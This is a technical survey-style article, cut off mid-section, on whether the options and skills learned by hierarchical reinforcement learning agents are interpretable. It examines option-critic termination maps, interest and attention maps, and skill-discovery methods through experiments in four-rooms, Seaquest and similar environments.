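# Interpreting the options and object-centric skills learned by hierarchical reinforcement learning agents

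## Options, skills and what it means to interpret them

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent learns behaviours that last many time steps, called options or skills, and a higher-level policy that chooses which one to run next. An ordinary agent controlling a robot chooses the force at each joint many times a second, while a hierarchical one might choose between opening a door and going to the charger, which is closer to how a person would describe what the robot does. Researchers have therefore long hoped that hierarchical agents would be easier to understand than other learned systems, because anyone who knew which option was running would know what the agent was doing. This depends on whether the learned options correspond to anything a person can recognise, such as an object, a place or a goal.

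### The options framework

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting this policy to raise the expected value of $r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$, where the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The standard mathematical model of such an environment is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Each action in this model lasts one step, so a complete record of what the agent did is a long list of single actions.

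The usual way of adding duration comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They defined an option as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

- the initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start;
- the internal policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs;
- the termination condition $\beta$ gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops on arriving there.

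One example is an option called open-the-door. Its initiation set contains only states where a door is present. Under its policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. Its termination condition ends the option once the door is open.

In state $s_t$, a higher-level policy $\mu$, called the policy over options, picks one of the options whose initiation sets contain $s_t$. The option's own policy then picks an action, the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$, and the option stops there with probability $\beta(s_{t+1})$. The option's policy keeps picking actions in this way until the option stops, and then $\mu$ picks again. This scheme, known as call-and-return execution, works much like a program calling a subroutine and waiting for it to finish. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so $\mu$ can mix long behaviours with single actions.

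Under call-and-return, the agent's next action depends on both the state and which option is running. Sutton and colleagues point out that an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may call for different actions in the same intermediate state. An observer who knows which option is running therefore has information that the state alone does not provide, though they may or may not be able to use it.

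"Skill" is a looser term than "option". It usually means a reusable learned behaviour, often a single policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ whose behaviour depends on an extra input, the code $z$. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a long overview of the field, note that researchers have mostly used the term informally, and that many methods fix some parts of the option triple in advance. Common choices are to let every option start in every state and to stop each option after a set number of steps. These shortcuts make learning easier, but they remove information that helps with interpretation. The initiation set and termination condition of open-the-door, for example, are good evidence of what the option is for. If an option can start anywhere and always stops after a set number of steps, researchers have to interpret it from its behaviour alone.

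### A doorway option in the four-rooms grid

The most popular small example in the field is the four-rooms domain, which Sutton and colleagues used in the same paper. It is a grid of cells divided by walls into four rooms, with a one-cell doorway between each pair of neighbouring rooms. The agent can choose to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it was.

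Each room has two doorways, and the authors supplied one option for reaching each, eight in all. Take the upper-left room, with one doorway in its east wall and one in its south wall. The option for walking to the east doorway looks like this:

- $I$ is every cell of the upper-left room, plus the south doorway, from which the agent can step into the room.
- $\pi$ follows a shortest path to the east doorway while keeping the chance of stumbling into the south doorway as low as possible.
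- $\beta(s) = 0$ for every cell inside the room and $\beta(s) = 1$ for every cell outside it, both doorways included.

Because the moves are noisy, the option can end by accident at the south doorway instead of the east one, but from any cell inside the room these are the only two places it can end. Sutton and colleagues summarise this in a model of the option, $p^o_{ss'} = \sum_k p(s',k)\,\gamma^k$, where $p(s',k)$ is the probability that the option ends in $s'$ after $k$ steps if it starts in $s$. For a doorway option, nearly all of these values are zero.

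The doorway options speed up planning a great deal when the goal is itself a doorway. The experiment used value iteration, which works out how good each state is by repeatedly passing values back from the states that can follow it. With single moves, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round. With the doorway options, they spread room by room, and every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with the doorway options alone could never solve the task, because those options lead only to doorways. The agent needed single moves as well. A description of its route in terms of options would then list the doorways it heads for, followed by a handful of moves that no option covers.

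These eight options need no interpretation because their designers chose the meanings first and then wrote the behaviour to fit. Training produces a learned option's behaviour first, so someone then has to find out whether that behaviour means anything.

### Where learned options come from

Methods for discovering options differ mainly in what they reward or imitate. Some search the agent's experience for bottleneck states, such as reaching a doorway or getting a key that opens up the rest of a game, and train one option to reach each state. Klissarov and colleagues trace several families of these methods. Others, such as option-critic, the best known, train every option only to increase the task reward. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) dropped the task reward and trained skills to be easy to tell apart. A fourth group divides recorded behaviour into recurring segments. *Unsupervised Hierarchical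 Skill Discovery* (2026) does this for the crafting games Craftax and Minecraft, where it puts collecting wood from different directions in the same cluster.

The newest source of options is foundation models, large networks trained on text and images, which can supply options in words. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model this way in option discovery. In robotics, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a system called π0.5 that predicts a phrase such as "pick up the plate" and then generates movements conditioned on that phrase.

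These sources of options differ greatly in how much human meaning they build in at the start. A bottleneck option has an identifiable state associated with it, and an option from a foundation model already has a name. Options learned from a task reward or a reward for being different need not be recognisable to a person.

### Five things "interpretable" can mean

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. They doubt that a single best definition exists. They list decomposition into sub-models as one possible constraint, and a hierarchy of options roughly satisfies it. When applied to options, "interpretable" covers at least five properties, and an option can have any one of them while lacking another.

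Distinctness, meaning that the skills differ in ways an observer can see, is the easiest property to get. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of several methods, describes an agent that learned fifty skills with the *Diversity is All You Need* method while controlling Half Cheetah, a simulated running body. The comparison shows twenty of these skills, chosen at random after ten million training steps. In each one, the body reaches a pose within a couple of steps and holds it until the episode ends. An observer can tell the poses apart and can predict what a skill will do after seeing it. A few of the poses might be easy to name, but two people working separately are unlikely to label all twenty the same way.

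An option is predictable if someone who knows the starting state and the option can say what the outcome will be. In the option model above, this means that most of the probability falls on a few end states, as with the walk to the doorway. An option can be predictable without being stable. For a test in the four-rooms grid, *Option Discovery in the Absence of Rewards with Manifold Analysis* (2020) used a baseline of random options, each of which takes the shortest path to a randomly chosen cell. Anyone who knows the cell knows where the option leads, but the options are not stable because each repetition of the experiment drew a new set of cells.

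Whether people agree on a description of a skill is a separate question, and the answer depends on the people as well as the agent. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) builds on a finding from cognitive psychology that people readily sort what they see into "basic-level" categories, such as running or kicking a ball. A labeller watches a short stretch of behaviour and either marks it as irrelevant or puts it in a category, and the agent receives extra reward for skills in the relevant categories. The experiments used a program in place of the labeller, so they do not measure how far real people agree. The paper also describes how methods that learn from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours can produce a set of skills that are all ways of running forward. Everyone could name these skills, but they would all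 get the same name because they are not distinct in kind.

Options are stable if training the agent again produces the same ones. An account of one agent's options is worth much less if the next training run produces different ones. In the four-rooms comparison just mentioned, eigenoptions and diffusion options, two methods that derive options from how the grid's cells connect, gave the same options in every repetition. But these options are not necessarily nameable, because their targets are peaks of functions computed from the grid's connections, and a person might not single out those cells as places.

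Options learned from demonstrations can be less consistent across training runs. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017) reports that different starting points for training can produce qualitatively different options in the same environment. *Diversity is All You Need* shows similar training curves for five random seeds, which is evidence that learning proceeds reliably but not that the five runs produced the same skills.

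The last property is the easiest to take for granted. An option is used, as we mean it here, if it causes the agent's choices in the way its description implies. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, tested this on a robot controller with two levels. The upper level, a model that takes in images and text, writes a plan of up to seven waypoints. Each waypoint has a target position for the arm, an open or closed gripper and a duration, so it is effectively a subgoal with a stopping time. The lower level turns each waypoint into movement. Anyone can read the plan and see where the arm is supposed to go.

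The researchers then erased the targets by replacing each target position given to the lower level with the arm's current position, leaving the camera images, the instruction and the random noise in the movement generator unchanged. If the plan were steering the arm, the arm should have stalled, but its movements changed by only 0.6% as much as they do when the random noise is redrawn. Swapping the main camera image changed them by 281% of that noise baseline. Over 500 simulated episodes, the success rate with the plan intact was 91.0%, and the utility of the plan, $U = SR(P) - SR(\tilde{P})$, the success rate with the real plan minus the rate with the erased one, was 0.0. The lower level could see the scene and the instruction, and nothing in its training had forced it to rely on the waypoints. It did respond somewhat to the planned durations, so even within one waypoint, part of the description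 was true of the robot's behaviour and part had almost no effect on it.

Xie and colleagues then changed the design and the training so that the target reaches every layer of the lower network. After this change, erasing the targets lowered success by 7.4 points, from 96.2%. With a cruder version of the fix, the movements responded very strongly to the target, at 348% of the noise baseline, but the robot largely stopped using vision to correct itself and succeeded only 15% of the time. A strong response to an option is therefore not enough to show that the option works as intended. The researchers built the original controller for the experiment by adapting π0.5, and they trained each version once. The testing method carries over to other robots, but the exact figures may not.

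An agent can also rely on an option that is neither informative nor stable. *Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022) trained option-critic with four options in the four-rooms grid. In the example it shows, one option ran 88% of the time, another ran 12%, and the other two never ran. The dominant option certainly caused most of what the agent did, but the only description that fits it is something like "solve the task", and an observer learns nothing new from that. The paper also reports that option-critic's options kept changing during training. *DDCO* (2017), a method for learning robot options from demonstrations, ran into the same imbalance, as well as several options that did essentially the same thing and a higher-level policy that ignored its options and worked with single actions.

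### The argument from hierarchy to understanding

Klissarov and colleagues argue for hierarchy using the example of a robot navigating a building. The forces at the robot's joints are hard to interpret, but a person can easily follow a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", and can step in to correct the robot. Some of the literature takes this interpretability for granted. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) classifies hierarchical policies as "inherently understandable", alongside rules and decision trees, but notes that researchers developed hierarchy to improve performance, not explainability. Of the twenty hierarchical works in that category, twelve had interpretability as a goal.

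Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent decides what to do by choosing among options.
2. Each option has a constant meaning.
3. People can identify that meaning.
4. So the sequence of options explains the agent's behaviour.

The premise that an agent decides by choosing among options holds only for options the agent uses. In a call-and-return system, $\mu$ picks an option and the option's policy produces the actions. But an agent that runs one option nearly all the time makes its real decisions inside that option, where the hierarchy does not help interpret them. For the robot with the idle waypoints, the planner's choice of target made no difference to success. The architecture looks the same whether or not the options are used, so establishing that they are takes an experiment of the kind Xie and colleagues ran.

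The 1999 definition of an option does not require its meaning to be constant. The internal policy is a function of the whole state, so an option could walk to the doorway in one room and circle a table in the next. An option has a constant meaning only if its behavior is predictable in all the states where the agent runs it, including those nobody observed. If the explanation is supposed to carry over to a retrained agent, the behavior must also remain stable after retraining.

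People can identify what options mean only if they can name them and the options differ enough that they don't all get the same name. A researcher who labels an option after watching a few episodes is guessing at its meaning. Researchers can test that guess by checking whether a second person would choose the same label, or could use the first person's label to predict what the agent does next.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't fully support the conclusion, because a list of options describes what the agent did at a coarser grain but doesn't explain why it chose those options. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and adds that options which agents learn on their own often overlap or become entangled. The paper's system, NEXUS, addresses these problems by design. Each skill has its own written reward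 function, and in the most transparent version a short list of rules chooses among the skills. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the agent surfaces if oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, otherwise fights if an enemy is close, otherwise rescues a diver if one is available, and otherwise fights.

NEXUS needs four rules with four conditions in total, and makes about three checks per decision. NUDGE, an earlier system that writes rules for single actions, needs sixteen rules with 46 conditions, and makes between 23 and 24 checks. These counts leave out the neural networks that carry out the skills. Emunds and colleagues say that an observer can see why the agent selected a skill and what training rewarded the skill for, but not how the skill produces its actions. They have not yet tested whether people understand NEXUS agents better than other agents.

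NEXUS also departs from the hierarchy that the argument describes. It chooses a skill again at every time step, so a skill lasts only as long as the rules keep selecting it. Much of the meaning in NEXUS also comes from outside the agent, because a language model drafted the rewards and rules from the game's manual, and people checked and adjusted the result. That is a sensible way to build a system one wants to understand, but it provides little evidence about what agents' own options mean, since the designers chose the meanings beforehand.

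A defender of the argument can reply that it need not hold for every hierarchical agent. Klissarov and colleagues say that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour, but that those that do can help people follow an agent's decisions. This claim is hard to dispute, but applying it requires finding out which of the five properties the options have for a given method and agent.

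## What visualisations of reward-trained options show

Researchers usually start interpreting a learned option by visualising it. They shade the cells of a grid by how likely the option is to stop there, chart which buttons it presses, colour a recorded path by the option that was running, or show which parts of the input the option receives. Many of these displays come from work on option-critic and its successors, which train options to raise the task reward. Each display records one component of an option. A label such as "go to the doorway" goes beyond what the display records, and whether it is justified depends heavily on the experimental setup.

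### Termination maps in four rooms

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method for learning options without subgoals, demonstrations or extra rewards. The only decision about the options made in advance is how many to learn. Training adjusts the internal policies, the termination conditions and the policy over options together to increase expected reward. Every option can start in any state, so the only clues to an option's purpose are what it does and where it stops.

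The first option-critic experiment used the four-rooms grid. The goal was in the east doorway, and the agent started each episode in a random cell elsewhere. Moves failed a third of the time, and the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved to a random cell in the lower-right room. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic agents recovered from this change faster than two agents that learned only single actions.

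Bacon and colleagues then drew a termination map for each option of the agent with four options. Walls are darkest, and lighter cells mark a higher probability of stopping. The light cells cluster near the doorways, and the paper reports the same tendency with eight options. In the 1999 experiment, Sutton and colleagues had built the doorways into the options by hand, whereas here the agent learned something similar from reward alone. Bacon and colleagues present this as consistent with the intuition that doorways make good subgoals.

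The goal's position is a confound, though, because the goal was in a doorway for the first 1,000 episodes. All the reward came from that cell, so the values that shape the termination conditions were arranged around a doorway from the start. The paper does not say whether the maps date from before or after the goal moved. The goal's position cannot directly explain the light cells at the other doorways, but visit frequency might. Option-critic adjusts termination probabilities most in the states the agent visits most, and every route between rooms passes through a doorway. All the weights in this experiment started at zero, which set every termination probability to 0.5, so a rarely visited cell can stay a middling shade whatever its role in the task.

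A simple check would be to train the agent with the goal in the middle of a room and see which doorways stay light. A related experiment suggests that the pattern is fragile. In *Options of Interest*, Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020) also trained option-critic with four options and a goal in a doorway, but fixed the policy over options to choose uniformly at random. The resulting options terminated everywhere, even though the grid had the same doorways, so the grid alone does not produce the pattern.

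### Coloured paths and button charts

Grids are easy to shade because they have few states. In Pinball, the agent steers a ball through a maze of irregular obstacles, and the state includes the ball's position and velocity. Bacon and colleagues instead drew the ball's path, colouring each stretch by the option that was running. Their example shows an agent with four options after 250 episodes. The ball travels from the top left corner to the goal in the bottom right, and all four colours appear. They also report that, across many successful paths, the red option consistently ran near the goal.

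That last remark matters more than the picture, because a single path cannot show whether the agent consistently uses an option in one place or just happened to use it there that time. Even with many paths, "the option used near the goal" describes when the agent selects the option, not whether the option slows the ball down, aims it, or does the same thing as the other three.

Bacon and colleagues also trained option-critic on four Atari games, using eight options per game, and it outscored DQN, a standard agent without options, in three of them. For the submarine game Seaquest, they drew a chart of action frequencies. Each column is an option, each row is one of the 18 joystick actions, and the shading shows how often the option took that action. They used the chart to show that a change to the training method made the options less deterministic, but did not use it to name the eight options.

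The well-known reading of Seaquest comes from a separate agent with only two options. Bacon and colleagues found that agent easy to interpret because one option's behaviour included the up button and the other's included the down button. They show frames from a typical switch, in which the submarine goes up under one option and then down under the other. A black-and-white bar above the frames marks which option was running. They note that an earlier method based on dividing up a graph of the game's states had found options with a similar structure, which is modest evidence that the split comes from the game and not just from option-critic.

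Labels such as "up" would let an observer predict the direction of travel but would reveal little about what the agent was trying to achieve. A submarine in Seaquest may go up to get oxygen, reach a diver, line up a shot or dodge a shark, and the label covers all of these. With two options, the agent also has to fit everything else it does, such as firing and moving sideways, into the same two policies. The result can't be assumed to hold for the eight-option agent, because the paper doesn't interpret that agent's options in this way.

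In 2026, Emunds and colleagues studied the same game more directly by scoring agents on named behaviours, including shooting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing, with a separate reward function for each. The comparison agents, which had no skill-specific rewards, mostly learned to shoot enemies, because that was how to score points. These agents received lists of objects instead of images, so the finding does not transfer directly to option-critic. But it does show that a direction label leaves out the purpose of the movement, since an agent could move up and down all game only to shoot enemies.

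### Why reward training makes options short

An option that lasts a single step means no more than the action it takes, and option-critic has a tendency to produce such options. The reason lies in how it trains the termination condition. When the agent arrives in state $s'$ with option $o$ running, compare two quantities. $Q(s',o)$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent carries on with $o$, and $V(s')$ is the expected discounted reward if it chooses an option afresh. Their difference is the advantage, $A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$. Bacon and colleagues proved that expected reward changes with the termination parameters $\vartheta$ as

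$$-\sum_{s',\,o} d(s',o)\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s',o),$$

where $d(s',o)$ measures how often the agent arrives in $s'$ with $o$ running, counting later arrivals for less. The minus sign means that a negative advantage pushes the termination probability up. If the agent could do better by choosing again, it learns to stop and choose again.

If the policy over options is greedy, it always picks the option with the highest value. $V(s')$ then equals the highest $Q(s',o)$, so no option can have a positive advantage. The best option has zero advantage, which leaves its termination probability unchanged, and every other option becomes more likely to terminate. Bacon and colleagues say this shortening of options is to be expected, since single actions are in theory enough to solve any Markov decision process and reward alone gives the agent no reason to keep its options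 long.

Their fix for the Atari games was to add a margin of 0.01 to every advantage, so that an option close to the best one gets a push towards continuing. Take a state where two options have values of 1.00 and 0.98:

| Option | $Q$ | $A = Q - V$ | $A + 0.01$ | Termination probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 | falls |
| Second | 0.98 | −0.02 | −0.01 | rises |

The margin keeps the first option's termination probability from rising, but the second's still rises. That is reasonable if the second option is really worse, but these values are estimates, and both options might truly be worth 0.99. The estimates could then easily swap places later in training, and the first option would be the one pushed towards stopping. If each option is ahead half the time with a gap of $g$, its average adjusted advantage is $0.01 - g/2$. At a gap of 0.02, the pushes towards stopping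 and continuing cancel out. With any larger gap, both options drift towards stopping in this state, even though neither is worse. The margin is also in the units of the task's reward, so 0.01 may be large in one game and negligible in another.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) report in *The Termination Critic* that option-critic's options tend to collapse into single actions late in training, which they attribute partly to noise in the value estimates. The termination map of such an option would be light all over. Chunduru and Precup showed the opposite failure in four rooms, where one option became dominant. There is no reason to terminate an option that is the best choice everywhere, so its map would be dark all over. Emunds and colleagues still describe collapse onto a single option as a common problem in 2026. Maps of either failure would be accurate but contain nothing to interpret.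 A doorway pattern seen partway through training could also fade as training continues, so a termination map should be labelled with the training step it shows.

### Deliberation cost and the termination critic

Penalising each termination can stop options from shrinking. The penalty is called a deliberation cost, by analogy with the effort of making a new decision. Chunduru and Precup say that it leads to longer options but that its size is hard to interpret. Harutyunyan and colleagues found the method highly sensitive to that size.

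Harutyunyan and colleagues compared option-critic with a deliberation cost against their own method, the termination critic, in a four-rooms task that deals with part of the goal problem described above. The agent saw the grid as an image from above, and the goal switched among eight fixed locations every 20 episodes. Only the part of the agent that valued the options received the goal's location. The options' internal policies and termination conditions did not, so where an option stopped could not depend on the current goal.

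With the deliberation cost, the termination maps tended towards a constant probability of stopping, either near zero in every cell or near one in every cell. The cost changes how long options last but does not favour one stopping place over another, so there is no reason to expect it to make options stop at recognisable places.

The termination critic takes reward out of the termination condition altogether. The internal policies still learn from reward, but the termination condition learns to make the option's end state predictable. The measure is the entropy of the end state $X_f$,

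$$H(X_f \mid o) = -\sum_x P(x \mid o)\,\log_2 P(x \mid o),$$

where $P(x \mid o)$ is the probability that option $o$ ends in state $x$, averaged over the states in which the agent starts it. Lower is better. An option that ends in one of two cells, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, has an entropy of $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 \approx 0.47$ bits. An option equally likely to end in any of 104 cells, about the size of the four-rooms grid, has an entropy of $\log_2 104 \approx 6.7$ bits. An option that always ends in the same cell scores a perfect zero.

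Because the objective averages over starting states, it favours options that end in fixed places over options defined by relations such as "nearest". An option that walks to the nearest doorway is easy to name, and anyone who knew where it started could predict where it would end. But if it ends at each of four doorways equally often, its entropy is 2 bits, while an option that always goes to the same undistinguished cell in the middle of a room gets zero, the best possible score. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose the averaging deliberately, because without it an option could end somewhere different for every starting state and still score zero.

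The objective also doesn't favour any particular end state, so where an option ends depends on how training unfolds. The update raises the termination probability in a state if the option is already more likely to end there than in the states it would otherwise reach. In a test environment with three states, the method usually settled on the most visited state, unless the termination probability there started out too low. The resulting four-rooms maps look meaningful, with small light patches on a dark background and distinct behaviour for each option, although some options kept more than one patch. Of the five properties listed earlier, these options have predictability because they were trained for it, and a compact patch is not evidence that the agent discovered an important place.

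Another experiment in the same paper supports this caution. The researchers made many sets of four options by hand, some leading to doorways, some to the centres of rooms and some to random cells, and varied how reliably each option stopped at its target. They measured how well an agent could plan with each set after ten rounds of value iteration, averaged over all possible goals. More predictable options generally gave better plans. The options learned by the termination critic did about as well as the better sets of random targets, while those learned with a deliberation cost had only a small advantage over single actions. So an option can stop predictably and be useful for planning even if its target is no more significant than a randomly chosen cell.

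### Interest maps

Khetarpal and colleagues replaced the initiation set, which either allows or forbids an option to start in each state, with an interest function $I_o(s)$ that is higher where the option is more suitable. The agent picks option $o$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $I_o(s)\,\mu(o \mid s)$, where $\mu$ is the policy over options. With two options that are equally likely under $\mu$ and have interests of 0.9 and 0.3, the agent picks them 75% and 25% of the time. Training raises $I_o(s)$ in states where choosing $o$ leads to more reward.

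In the four-rooms experiment with the uniform random $\mu$, agents with interest functions reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps than option-critic, averaged over 70 runs. Each option's interest map was bright in a different region. The termination conditions came to match the interest maps, and most were specific to one room. Because $\mu$ was fixed and uniform, the interest functions alone determined the choice of option, so the maps are an unusually reliable guide to where the agent chooses each one. When $\mu$ is also learned, as in the paper's later experiments, an option can have high interest in a state where the agent rarely picks it.

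Those later experiments changed the task partway through. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar, the researchers removed whichever goal the agent had visited more. They drew the interest maps at several points in training, along with the agent's paths, with red and yellow dots marking the two options. By the end of the first task, one option covered a lower diagonal part of the maze and the other covered a different region. Both regions shifted after the goal was removed, so a map from the first task would have misdescribed the agent later on.

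Half Cheetah, a simulated running body, gives a clearer case. The agent first earned reward for running forward, and a timeline shows it switching between two options, one that dragged its limbs and one that took much larger, hopping steps. The researchers then rewarded running backward instead. At the end of this second task, the dragging option still moved forward, but the hopping option moved backward. Khetarpal and colleagues count this as a success because the agent kept some ability at both tasks, while both of option-critic's options ended up going backward. The result also shows that a description of an option can become wrong when the task changes, since "hop forward" fit the hopping option after the first task but not after the second.

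The closest example to an object-directed option comes from MiniWorld, a three-dimensional environment that the agent sees in the first person. The agent had to find a red box in a closed room. Frames from one episode show one option turning to scan the room and the other heading for the box once the agent had located it. The labels "turn" and "go forward" fit these frames as well as "search" and "approach the box" do, because an agent facing the only box in the room approaches it by walking forward. After the researchers replaced the red box with a blue one, they described the second option as used mainly for moving forward, and the first for jittery movement such as turning and scanning, which also fits the plainer labels. Someone could test which reading is right by moving the box to one side during the approach and checking whether the second option follows it.

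### Attention maps

In Chunduru and Precup's attention option-critic, every option has a mask $h_o$ of numbers between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies its observation by the mask, entry by entry, before computing that option's value, policy and termination probability. The mask has an advantage over heat maps drawn afterwards because it is part of the computation. If an entry is exactly zero, that part of the input cannot affect the option. A small value such as 0.1 guarantees much less, because later layers of the network can scale the signal back up.

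In the four rooms environment, the observation is a list with one entry per cell, all zeros except for a 1 at the agent's position, so the mask is effectively a map of the grid. When the agent is in a cell where an option's mask is zero, that option receives only zeros and cannot tell where the agent is. The masks in the paper's main example divide the grid into distinct areas. The agent used its four options 19.5%, 34.3%, 8.1% and 38.1% of the time, far more evenly than option-critic did.

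Most of this follows from the training objective, which penalised similarity between the masks of different options and abrupt changes in a mask between neighbouring steps of a path. Chunduru and Precup tried many weights for these two penalties and kept the ones that gave the most diverse options, judging partly by eye. The maps therefore show that an agent can solve the task with its options confined to separate areas, and which areas it settled on, but they can't show that the task naturally falls into four parts. When the researchers assigned one room to each option, as a person might, the agent learned more slowly than with learned masks. Allowing two options per room helped, but learning was still slower than with either learned masks or plain option-critic.

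Chunduru and Precup also check the maps against behaviour, which few of these studies do. Over ten runs with different goals, a single option clearly dominated the attention in 68% of the grid, and two options competed in most of the rest. The probability that an option ran in a state where its mask was below 0.01 was 0.17. They take this to mean that usage largely follows attention, but an agent that picked among four options at random would run each a quarter of the time, so 0.17 is a smaller improvement on chance than the tidy maps suggest.

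The masks were more stable than interest functions when the task changed. After the researchers moved the goal or blocked a doorway, the masks stayed in place and each option kept to its area, while option-critic relearned its options from scratch. Part of this stability may come from freezing the main body of the network before the second task.

For Seaquest, Chunduru and Precup trained two options and applied the masks to the network's high-level features instead of the image. One option ran about 70% of the time and, in their description, appeared to focus on the fish and divers near the middle of the screen. The other seemed to focus on the oxygen bar and on new objects entering at the edges. This is an interpretation of gameplay, since the masks do not correspond to screen locations and each feature they cover can combine information from the whole screen. It also differs from the up-and-down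 interpretation of option-critic's two options in the same game. Both descriptions could be right because they concern different agents, but in that case the game does not force every agent to divide its behaviour in the same way.

A skill's share of all steps can also mislead, because it depends on how often the skill is allowed. Emunds and colleagues tested a version of NEXUS in which rules determine which skills are allowed and a learned policy chooses among them. They report that the surfacing skill ran in only 7% of all steps, but in 70% of the steps where the rules allowed it. Rescuing divers ran in 20% of all steps, but in only 30% of those where it was allowed. Surfacing would therefore look like the minor skill on a timeline of the whole game, although the agent usually chose it when it was allowed. When the researchers replaced the learned choice with a random one among the allowed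 skills, the agent's scores dropped noticeably, which is better evidence that the choice matters than any timeline would be.

An appendix to the attention option-critic paper examines attention to individual objects in the Atari game Asterix. A separate network produced a mask over the pixels of each frame. The researchers detected objects automatically, as connected patches in the image, and wrote them into the training objective. The objective rewarded the two options for attending to objects differently, discouraged attention to the background, and kept attention even within each object. The masks clearly show where each option receives input. Although the objective was built around objects, the options divided the game by position instead of taking an object each. One specialised in situations where the player's character was in the upper half of the screen, and the other in situations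 where it was in the lower half. The method also needed more tuning than the feature-level version, and performed about as well as option-critic.

### The Compass task and the maze

A method can produce perfectly readable options in one task and unreadable ones in another. Young and Sutton (2023), in *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning*, trained options to imitate the results of a search. In each state, the agent simulates many possible futures and works out which actions lead to the most reward. It then trains a set of options so that at least one of them matches the search for the next $K$ steps. The loss is

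$$-\log \sum_n \rho(n \mid s_0) \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \pi_n(a_k \mid s_k),$$

where $a_k$ is an action sampled from the search's recommendation in state $s_k$, $\pi_n$ is the policy of option $n$, and $\rho$ weights the options using only the first state. The product means that an option gets credit for matching the whole stretch of actions, which encourages the options to specialise. These options always run for a fixed number of steps, so they have no termination maps. Young and Sutton drew arrow maps, in which each cell has an arrow pointing in the option's most likely direction, with a length that shows how likely it is.

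The Compass task is a 15-by-15 grid. One edge gives a reward of 1 and the other three give −1, and the agent can find out which edge is good only by simulation. The best path goes straight to the good edge. If that edge is five steps away, a single policy covering all four possibilities gives each direction a probability of 1/4 at every step, so it produces the right path with probability $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.001. With four options, one per direction, the agent chooses a direction only once, so the probability is 1/4. After 200,000 steps of training, the four learned options matched the four directions almost exactly, and the arrow maps made it clear which was which.

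The researchers designed the task to have four behaviours to find and gave the agent four options. The clean maps also depended on a setting that controls how random the search's recommendations are. With ten times as much randomness, the agent performed nearly as well, earning an average return of about 0.9, and each option still leaned towards one direction, but the options became much more chaotic and harder to read.

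In the harder task, the agent had to solve a maze of size 5 by moving around a separate 8-by-8 grid. The grid had a button in the middle of each edge, one for each direction in the maze. Every eighth step, the agent moved one cell through the maze in the most recently selected direction. Planning with five learned options worked much better than planning with a single learned policy, but Young and Sutton did not find the options particularly interpretable, though a person might again expect four options, one per button. They drew arrow maps for all five options in five maze situations and could point out only one option with a strong tendency, which was to move upwards.

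They then measured how well the option predicts which button the agent reaches first, which the maps had failed to show. From each of 1,000 random situations, they ran every option repeatedly and recorded the first button reached. With all situations pooled, knowing the option removed only 0.19 of the 1.31 nats of uncertainty about the button, or about 15%. (Four equally likely buttons would give 1.39 nats.) Within a single situation, it removed 0.36 of 0.87 nats on average, or about 41%. In Compass, by contrast, an option's direction would determine exactly which edge the agent reached from any starting cell.

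So the maze options differed from one another, and the choice of option affected what the agent did next. But the options did not correspond to fixed buttons, because the same option could favour one button in one maze and another in the next. Each option might still correspond to a consistent behaviour, such as following a corridor or turning back from a dead end. A single arrow map would not show this, because each map covers only one maze.

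## Whether skills trained to differ from one another are meaningful

Unlike Young and Sutton's method, many others directly train skills to differ from one another and use no task reward. A neural network can easily tell the resulting skills apart, but it may rely on differences that a person would never notice.

### Rewarding skills that are easy to tell apart

These methods usually measure difference by mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another. For the state $S$ and the skill code $Z$, it is

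$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S).$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about which code the agent is using before we see the state, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains after we see it. The value is high when the agent uses many codes equally often and each code leads to states from which we can identify it.

$H(Z \mid S)$ is too hard to compute exactly in a large environment, so *Diversity is All You Need* estimates it with a second network, the discriminator. Training repeats these steps:

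1. The program picks a code $z$ at random, each with the same probability $p(z)$, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. The agent acts according to its policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$.
3. In each state the agent visits, the discriminator looks at the state and guesses the code. It gives the true code a probability $q(z \mid s)$.
4. The agent receives a reward of $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, and the discriminator learns to guess better.

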